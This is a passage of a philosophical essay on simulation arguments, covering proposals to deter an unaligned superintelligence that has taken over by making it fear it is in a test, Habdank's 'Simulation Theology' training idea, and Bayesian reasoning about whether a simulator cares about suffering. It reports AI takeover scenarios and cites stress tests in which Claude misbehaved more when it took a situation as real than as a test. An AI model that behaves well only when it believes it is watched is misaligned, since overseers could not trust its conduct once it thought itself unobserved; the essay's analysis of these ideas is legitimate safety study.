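Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, made the objection about opposite tests before the post appeared. In *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* (Soares, 2022), he asks why simulators would give a paperclip maximizer extra resources for being nice to humans, when they could as easily reward it for being good at achieving its own goals or for filling the universe with molecular corkscrews.

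Soares mainly argues against a broader hope based on decision theory. Under some theories, an agent should take into account that others may predict its choice and act on the prediction. Two agents that follow such a theory can cooperate without ever meeting, and some people conclude that a superintelligence would therefore be considerate to everyone. Soares replies that it would cooperate only to get more of what it wants. If it wants paperclips, somebody has to give it paperclips in return, and our decisions have to depend on what it will actually do. He doubts that many simulators care enough about humans to make that trade, given how many other things they could get instead. Threats wouldn't work either, because an agent that gave in to them would attract more. He allows that friendly aliens might buy stored copies of human minds from the superintelligence that had killed us.

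Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, proposes that humans provide the incentive for an AI to spare them. If our civilisation builds a superintelligence that shares our values, we should run many simulations of societies that are about to build AI. Some of those societies will lose control of their AI. If the AI leaves the humans alone and changes its own code so that it can never harm them, the simulators give it ten real planets. Otherwise, it gets at most a server to run on.

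An AI that has just taken over can't tell whether it is in one of these simulations. Sparing the Earth would lose it one planet if its world is real and gain it ten if its world is one of the tests. A paperclip maximizer should therefore spare the Earth if it thinks the chance of being in a test is more than one in eleven. Matolcsi thinks the chance would be much higher, because successful civilisations could run as many simulations as they needed. He also argues that there is reason to expect friendly simulators, because descendants of humans have at least as much reason to simulate the Earth as unaligned AIs do, and probably more.

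Matolcsi considers the possibility that an AI that can't turn the Earth into a factory would mainly lose time, because it might start settling the universe later. He estimates that a year's delay would lose the AI at most one hundred-millionth of the resources it could reach, and thinks a successful civilisation could compensate it for that too.

In the discussion with Matolcsi, Soares objected that there may be too few successful civilisations to provide enough reward. If our success would have required 75 lucky coin tosses, only about one world in 4 × 10^22 that started out like ours would succeed. Even if the successful worlds gave up everything, they would struggle to secure a single star for the others. Matolcsi doesn't believe our chances are that low, and he thinks other civilisations roughly like ours could make the same offer. Another commenter pointed out that a victorious AI could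 run simulations too. If it ran far more of them than humans did, young AIs would mostly be in simulations where nobody rewarded mercy.

Also, the people who make the promise today may not want to keep it later. Matolcsi worries that after a million years of safety, he might no longer think it worth giving up ten planets to save people in less fortunate worlds. The commenter Wei Dai doubted that anything we do now could bind our future selves.

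Even if the bargain works, it protects the AI's makers and does little for the people the AI simulates. Matolcsi wants the AI to commit itself while it is young and easy to fool. As it settles more of the universe, it should become more confident that its world is real, because few simulators would bother to simulate so much. By the time it runs ancestor simulations on planet-sized computers, it may no longer be much afraid that it is in a simulation itself. Its early promise to leave its makers alone also wouldn't cover people it created a million years later.

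The bargain also requires simulations in which some AIs fail the test and kill people. Matolcsi would like the humans in them to be unconscious or played by actors who consented. If neither is possible, he wants everyone to have an afterlife good enough to make them glad they existed. Because he probably wouldn't create conscious humans for these simulations, he takes his own consciousness as some evidence that he isn't in exactly this kind of simulation. But a less scrupulous civilisation could protect unsimulated people by repeatedly letting AIs kill conscious simulated people.

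A kind civilisation could offer a similar bargain on behalf of simulated people by giving planets to any superintelligence that treats the people it simulates well. It would then have to simulate superintelligences mature enough to run whole worlds. These would take much more computing power to simulate and would be much harder to fool.

### Christiano's test of whether a civilisation is kind

Paul Christiano has described a test of how people treat those they simulate. He imagines a civilisation that doubts it can build an AI with good values. The civilisation simulates a planet like its own until intelligent life evolves there. When the simulated people have almost reached its stage of development, it shows them the real world and hands control to them. Because they run on computers, they can think much faster than their creators and soon overtake them.

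If every civilisation did this, they would in effect exchange worlds, and Christiano thinks that would be much better for everyone than a 10% risk of extinction. But unkind civilisations would accept control of another world without giving up their own. The simulators should therefore test the simulated people first, and hand over control only if those people would do the same for a civilisation they had simulated. Anyone deciding whether to make such an offer has to consider that they may be taking the test themselves, in which case making the offer would get them out of the simulation.

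Christiano calls the plan implausible and even insane. It depends on how accurately simulators can judge people's intentions, and on whether people can seem kind during the test and break their word afterwards. Simulating a whole civilisation might also take a great deal of computing power. But he suggests the simulators could mostly study individuals and groups facing the important decisions, and might be able to predict what a world like ours would do without simulating more than 100,000 people at once.

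This plan would give some simulated people far more than mercy, since they would inherit a real world. But an indifferent superintelligence doesn't have the problem the plan is meant to solve. It has already been built and has its goals, so it would hand over its world only if it thought the reward for passing the test was worth more than the world. The plan also gives simulators no reason to look after a civilisation that fails, even though its people may have lived through an entire history so that somebody could test them.

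### Simulation Theology

Most of these arguments depend on a superintelligence working out that somebody may be judging it. Habdank instead proposes training AI systems on a worldview he calls Simulation Theology, in which somebody is judging them. In this worldview, our universe is a simulation run by a "Higher-Level Optimizer", which uses human lives as training data for minds that will later work in base reality, as engineers train robots in virtual worlds before giving them bodies. If humans died out or stopped producing useful data, the optimizer would have no reason to continue the simulation, and the AI would end with it.

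The AI would then have three reasons to protect people: they are what the world is for, its own survival depends on theirs, and the optimizer sees everything it does. Habdank doesn't think belief in a simulation would be enough without a purpose of this kind. He notes that Hanson concluded nearly the opposite from the simulation hypothesis, that people who might be simulated should care less about others.

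Habdank expresses the deterrent as a condition. A harmful plan is irrational for the AI if:

p × q × L > G

Here p is the probability the AI gives to the worldview, q the probability that the plan would make the optimizer intervene or end the simulation, L the value the AI places on the simulation continuing, and G what it expects to gain from the plan. If p is 1%, q is 10% and L is a million, the AI should reject any harmful plan that would gain it less than 1,000. If p falls to zero, nothing deters it. Habdank argues that the AI could never safely treat q as small, because it can't see how much harm the optimizer tolerates.

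Habdank has not trained a model on the worldview and reports no experimental results. To test the proposal, he suggests comparing nine versions of the same model, including one trained on the full worldview, others each trained on a single part of it, one trained on an equally elaborate story with no bearing on behaviour, and one given the same rules without the story. The evidence he cites is indirect. In one set of stress tests, for example, the language model Claude misbehaved less when it stated that it was being tested than when it stated that the situation was real. This suggests that believing in an observer can change what a model does, but not that a model would come to believe in the optimizer.

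The optimizer in Habdank's worldview is an indifferent simulator. It wants humans to be free and varied because that produces better data, and it has evidently tolerated all the harm in human history. The AI isn't allowed to tolerate such harm, but its protection might not extend to people it simulates. The optimizer can get the data it wants only from the humans it is training, and presumably those wouldn't include people the AI created. Unless the AI counted simulated people as part of humanity, it could believe everything in the worldview, protect its makers and still run a simulation full of plagues.

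Habdank wants the AI both to fear the observer and to share the purpose of protecting people, because an AI that only fears being caught will behave well only while it believes someone is watching. A simulator that is kind out of fear has the same weakness. The welfare of the people it simulates is still not one of its final goals, so it has no reason to do more for them than it expects a judge to reward. If it thinks the judge counts deaths, it may cure plagues and ignore chronic pain.

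A judge that could read the simulator's mind, as the simulator can read its inhabitants' minds, could reward only simulators that really care about the people they simulate. An indifferent simulator would then have a reason to change its final goals, as Häggström's captured paperclip maximizer did when it agreed to value ecosystems for the sake of a mountain of paperclips. If the simulator made the change, it would go on caring about its inhabitants even after discovering that there had never been a judge.

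## What the state of our world implies about a possible simulator

Our simulator, if we have one, may not want what superintelligences generally want. Suppose that 99 out of 100 superintelligences care about the people they simulate, and that all 100 run the same number of simulations. Suffering like ours appears in 1% of the caring ones' simulations and in all of the indifferent one's. The 99 caring superintelligences together then produce about as many worlds like ours as the single indifferent one. People who knew only that they were simulated could be 99% confident that their simulator cared about them, but that would fall to about 50% if they also knew that their world had plagues and famines.

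### Weighing the kinds of simulator

*Probability and consequences of living inside a computer simulation* (2020) treats the simulated share in Bostrom's formula as "only a baseline probability". We should adjust it by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence, although the paper considers the other relevant factors almost impossible to evaluate. Suffering is one of them, and we can see how the adjustment works even without reliable numbers. Each kind of simulator gets a weight:

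w = p × n × s

- p is the number of simulators of this kind for each unsimulated civilisation.
- n is the average number of simulations with conscious people that each of them runs.
- s is the chance that one of those simulations contains suffering like ours.

The weight is the number of simulated worlds like ours that this kind of simulator creates for each unsimulated civilisation. Let W be the sum of all the weights. If every unsimulated civilisation also goes through suffering like ours, and all these worlds have the same number of people, then:

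probability that we are simulated = W / (W + 1)

probability that a simulator of this kind created our world, if we are simulated = w / W

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 unsimulated civilisations produce 30 caring simulators and 70 indifferent ones, and that each simulator runs 10 simulations. Suppose also that suffering like ours appears in 1% of the caring simulators' simulations and in all of the indifferent simulators' simulations. The caring simulators then create 3 worlds like ours and the indifferent ones create 700, alongside the 1,000 unsimulated worlds. The probability that we are simulated is 703/1,703, or about 41%. If we are, the probability that our simulator cares about us is 3/703, or about 0.4%.

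The table compares this case with two variations, and gives the probabilities before and after we take suffering into account.

| Assumptions | Chance that we are simulated, before | After | Chance that our simulator cares, if we have one, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 50% | 41% | 30% | 0.4% |
| Indifferent simulators run only 0.1 conscious simulations each | 23% | 1% | 98% | 30% |
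| Half of the caring simulators' worlds contain such suffering | 50% | 46% | 30% | 18% |

### Why the same suffering leads to opposite conclusions

Facal, who expects simulators to be kind, takes suffering as evidence that we aren't simulated, while Miller and Turchin think it points to an indifferent simulator. Either view can be reasonable, depending on who runs most simulations. If indifferent simulators run an average of only 0.1 conscious simulations each, 300 of the 307 simulated worlds have caring simulators, and 297 of those 300 lack suffering like ours. Observing such suffering rules out those 297 worlds and lowers our chance of being simulated from 23% to 1%.

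If indifferent simulators run 10 simulations each, there are 1,000 simulated worlds, and seeing suffering rules out the same 297. That leaves 703, so we are still fairly likely to be simulated, but almost all of those worlds have an indifferent simulator.

Cannon's belief in a compassionate creator makes sense if caring simulators have good reasons to allow suffering, so that s is close to 1 even for them. If s were 1 for both kinds of simulator, suffering would not be evidence either way, and the figures would stay at 50% and 30%. The usual excuses for a caring simulator are attempts to raise s for caring simulators. Most are weak, and even one good enough to raise it to a half leaves only an 18% chance that our simulator cares, because caring simulators were a minority to begin with.

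### Which simulators create worlds like ours

A simulator might run no conscious simulations or billions of them, so n can vary far more than s, which must be between 0 and 1. A few unusual simulators could therefore create most of the worlds like ours. These simulators might include the rare people who break a ban on ancestor simulations.

Such people wouldn't be typical of their civilisation. Someone who defies a ban meant to protect simulated people probably cares less about them than the people who passed it. Suppose that in three of the 1,000 civilisations, one person evades the ban and runs 100 simulations with suffering like ours. The three would create 300 such worlds, a hundred times as many as all the caring simulators combined.

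Caring simulators could also run many simulations, but mostly of worlds unlike ours. Saad thinks much of the future's expected positive value lies in scenarios with large-scale simulations of paradise. If each of the 30 caring simulators also ran a million paradises, over 99.99% of simulated people would have a simulator that cared about them. This wouldn't make our own simulator more likely to care about us, because we can see that we don't live in a paradise.

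For indifferent simulators, n depends on whether they need conscious people. Greene argues that simulated people would behave like unsimulated people only if the computations governing them were nearly the same as those of a human mind, so we should expect them to be conscious. But as discussed earlier, a forecaster might manage with a rougher model. The answer matters because reducing n from 10 to 0.1 raised the chance of a caring simulator from 0.4% to 30%.

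Katja Grace doubts that anyone would run many simulations of people like us, which is also relevant to n. A commenter on her post *are we so good to simulate* replied that only a few are necessary, because as far as we know there is only one unsimulated version of us. The illustrative example supports this, since we have a 41% chance of being simulated even though nine civilisations in ten run no simulations and the rest run only ten each.

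The example counts worlds, which works only if each world has the same number of conscious people. If an indifferent simulator saves computing power by making only a tenth as many people conscious, its 700 worlds count as only 70. Our chance of being simulated then falls to about 7%, and if we are simulated, the chance that our simulator cares rises to about 4%.

### Malevolent simulators and the evidence of pleasure

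A malevolent simulator, one that wants people to suffer, needs conscious victims, so it can't use unconscious models as an indifferent one might. Suppose one of the 1,000 civilisations produces a malevolent simulator, which runs 10 simulations, all with suffering like ours. If the 70 indifferent simulators create 700 such worlds, its 10 add little to the total. But if they create only 7, because they mostly use unconscious models, the malevolent simulator has created half of the 20 simulated worlds like ours. If indifferent simulators rarely need conscious people, then a malevolent simulator of our world is a serious possibility even if such simulators are very rare.

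That calculation assumes that a malevolent simulator would create worlds like ours, which is doubtful. Our world has friendship, music, good meals and anaesthetics. A superintelligence that wanted as much suffering as possible could create a much worse world with the same computer. If only 1% of its simulations looked like ours, it would have created an average of 0.1 worlds like ours, and the chance that our simulator was malevolent would fall from 50% to about 1%.

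Someone could defend the malevolent hypothesis by reversing the excuses made for a good simulator. Perhaps we have pleasures so that losing them hurts more, hope so that we don't give up and die, and freedom so that we can torment one another. These excuses fail for much the same reason as the originals. A superintelligence could make people suffer without providing so much pleasure, for example by giving them memories of a happiness they never had or by stopping them from getting used to their misfortunes.

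The pleasures in our world are weaker evidence against a simulator with a more specific kind of malice. It might enjoy watching ambitions fail, in which case it would need people who have ambitions and sometimes succeed. It might hate one person and create everyone else as background. We can't estimate how common such tastes are, but they seem less likely than indifference to arise by accident, because a goal must involve suffering to be malevolent but can be indifferent just by leaving people out.

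Pleasure is also weak evidence that a simulator cares about us. Evolution tends to give animals both pleasure and pain, because they steer animals towards food and mates and away from fire. A simulator that copies an evolved species, or lets one evolve, will include both even if it is indifferent to how that species feels. Evidence of care would have to be something evolution doesn't explain, such as pain that faded once it could no longer help anybody survive. But people dying of burns or cancer often feel terrible pain that does them no good, as we should expect if our world is unsimulated or has an indifferent simulator.

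### Whether we can count people this way

In *A Stranger Priority?*, Carlsmith (2022) explains when we can infer our own chance of being simulated from the share of a group that is simulated. Suppose you wake up in a white room with the number 3 on your hand. A truthful sign says that there are ten people in rooms like this, nine of them simulated, and that each has a randomly chosen number. You should be 90% confident that you are simulated. The 3 makes no difference, because you were equally likely to get it either way. Carlsmith calls a group "admissible" if everything else you know about yourself is also equally likely whether or not you are simulated.

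Unlike the 3, suffering makes it somewhat less likely that we are simulated, because in the illustrative example it appears in all of the unsimulated worlds but only about 70% of the simulated ones. The factor s corrects for this by restricting the count to worlds that look like ours. Other facts may need a similar correction. For instance, a person with an ordinary life might take it as evidence against being simulated, thinking that simulators prefer exciting lives. Carlsmith replies that large numbers can overwhelm even strong evidence. If simulated people outnumber the others by a billion to one, and a life as dull as yours is a million times more likely outside a simulation, the odds are still a thousand to one in favor of your being simulated.

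It is also unclear what we know about suffering. Harris discusses a similar problem with the age of the universe in *Summary*, a short account of a paper by the philosopher Teruji Thomas. Few simulations would really run through ten billion nearly lifeless years, but many might contain people to whom the universe looks that old. One solution is to count everyone whose world looks like ours.

If we treat suffering in the same way, s becomes the chance that a simulation appears to somebody inside it to contain suffering like ours. This weakens the evidence against a caring simulator, which can fake other people's pain but not yours. The evidence is therefore weaker for a comfortable person who has only read about famines than for somebody who is starving.

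Some writers doubt that the simulated share should settle how confident we are that we're simulated. In *A Bayesian Approach to the Simulation Argument*, Kipping (2020) points out that nobody has shown such simulations to be technically possible. He averages over models with and without them, and finds that our chance of being simulated stays below 50%, approaching it as the number of simulations goes to infinity. The limit depends on the prior probability he gives to models with simulations. If we give a 50% chance to conscious simulations being possible, the 41% in the example falls to about 21%. The 0.4% doesn't change, because models without simulations contain no simulators of either kind.

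*Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (2014) weights each mind by its algorithmic probability instead of counting all minds equally. Roughly, the shorter the computer program needed to specify a mind, the higher its algorithmic probability. If simulated minds had half the weight of unsimulated ones on average, our chance of being simulated would fall from 41% to 26%. Again, the chance that our simulator cares would stay the same unless the two kinds of simulator created minds of different weight.

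The paradises raise a harder problem under the self-sampling assumption, on which we should reason as if we were chosen at random from a larger class of observers. If that class includes people in paradise, and caring simulators run a million paradises each, it is very surprising that we aren't in one. Our ordinary lives would then be strong evidence against caring simulators running so many. Carlsmith makes a similar point about the citizens of advanced civilisations, who may greatly outnumber simulated people. He prefers the self-indication assumption, which favours hypotheses with more observers in our situation, but he thinks it makes us certain that the universe is infinite and then leaves us unsure how to reason.

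In an infinite universe there may be infinitely many simulated and unsimulated people, which would leave the simulated share undefined. Bostrom suggests using density instead. We would center a sphere on the computer in base reality that runs our simulation, work out the share of people inside it who are simulated, and see what value that share approaches as the sphere grows. Carlsmith says this method has significant problems. But cosmologists need some way to compare how common different observations are in an infinite universe even if nobody is simulated, so the difficulty isn't specific to simulators.

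### What simulated people can know about base reality

Our only evidence about p and n comes from the world around us, including its computers, its history and its attempts to build AI. If we are simulated, this is evidence about a simulation. Someone might study human engineers, decide that indifferent superintelligences are common, and conclude that one of them created our world. That person would be using evidence from our world to describe the simulator's world, which they have never observed.

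Carlsmith discusses two versions of this objection to Bostrom's argument. The first is that the argument undermines itself, because the more confident we become that we are simulated, the less reason we have to trust the figures for computing power that led us to that conclusion. The second is that the argument is selectively sceptical, because accepting it means trusting those figures while doubting that the stars are real, although we have at least as much evidence for the stars.

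Bostrom replies that at least one of his three propositions holds whether or not we are simulated. If we are, base reality must contain at least one simulation, and the third proposition is true. If we aren't, our evidence about computing power is reliable and the original argument applies. This may save his conclusion, but it doesn't help us work out a simulator's values. If we are simulated, we learn from the reply only that somebody runs a simulation. If we aren't, we can trust our evidence about how civilisations develop, but there is no simulator to apply it to.

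In *Simulation Expectation*, Thomas (2024) tries to avoid the problem by first assuming that we are not simulated, so that our evidence does describe base reality. Suppose that, on this assumption, there is a 1% chance that our descendants will run a million simulations of worlds like ours and a 99% chance that they will run none. The expected ratio of simulated to unsimulated people is then 10,000 to 1. Thomas proves that if we have no other relevant evidence, the odds that we are simulated are at least as high as this ratio.

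Carlsmith accepts the mathematics but not the conclusion. He imagines a world in which simulations seem far too expensive, everyone abhors them, and an asteroid will probably kill everybody. Forecasters still give a one-in-a-billion chance that their descendants will run a billion billion simulations. By Thomas's reasoning, these people should be almost certain they are simulated. Carlsmith thinks they could instead lower their one-in-a-billion estimate. If we accept that we can't be among the few unsimulated people in a world full of simulations, we have to revise some belief, and we may choose to revise our estimate of how likely such a world is.

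There is a lot of freedom in that choice. Carlsmith starts with someone who is sure that they aren't simulated but thinks there is a 20% chance that most people like them are. He describes ways to make these beliefs consistent that leave the person about 0%, 20%, 36% or nearly 100% confident that they are simulated. All of them have drawbacks, and he doesn't know which is right.

We could try to adapt Thomas's method to simulators' values, because his proof works for any pair of properties. In the illustrative example, the method would give odds of at least 0.7 to 1 that we have an indifferent simulator rather than none, and at least 0.003 to 1 that we have a caring one rather than none. These are only minimums because they leave out the possibility that base reality contains no unsimulated people like us, for instance because its inhabitants never suffered as we do and created us out of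 curiosity. Such worlds could add any amount to either figure, so the method doesn't tell us which kind of simulator is more likely.

Even running simulations ourselves might not tell us much. Kipping holds that if humans began to run them, it would become very probable that we are simulated, because we would know that simulations were possible. Harris notes that most simulations probably don't contain simulations of their own, so running some could be evidence that we are in base reality. In the example, 100 of the 1,000 unsimulated civilisations run simulations. If only 1% of the 703 simulated civilisations can do so, about 7 do, and a civilisation that runs simulations has a 7% chance of being simulated. If 10% can, as in base reality, the chance stays at 41%.

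If our world is simulated, we can't judge how closely it resembles base reality without knowing the simulator's purpose. So we can't tell whether to trust the evidence we hoped to infer that purpose from.

The factor s is less uncertain, because it depends less on what base reality is like. In any universe, a simulator that cares about its inhabitants has a reason to prevent pointless suffering, and an indifferent one doesn't. We can therefore be fairly confident that suffering makes an indifferent simulator more likely relative to a caring one, even if we can't say how likely either was to begin with. Suppose someone at first thinks a caring simulator is ten times as likely as an indifferent one. If s is 1% for caring simulators and 100% for indifferent ones, that person should end up thinking an indifferent simulator is ten times as likely. If caring simulators instead allow such suffering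 half the time, the person should still think a caring one is five times as likely.
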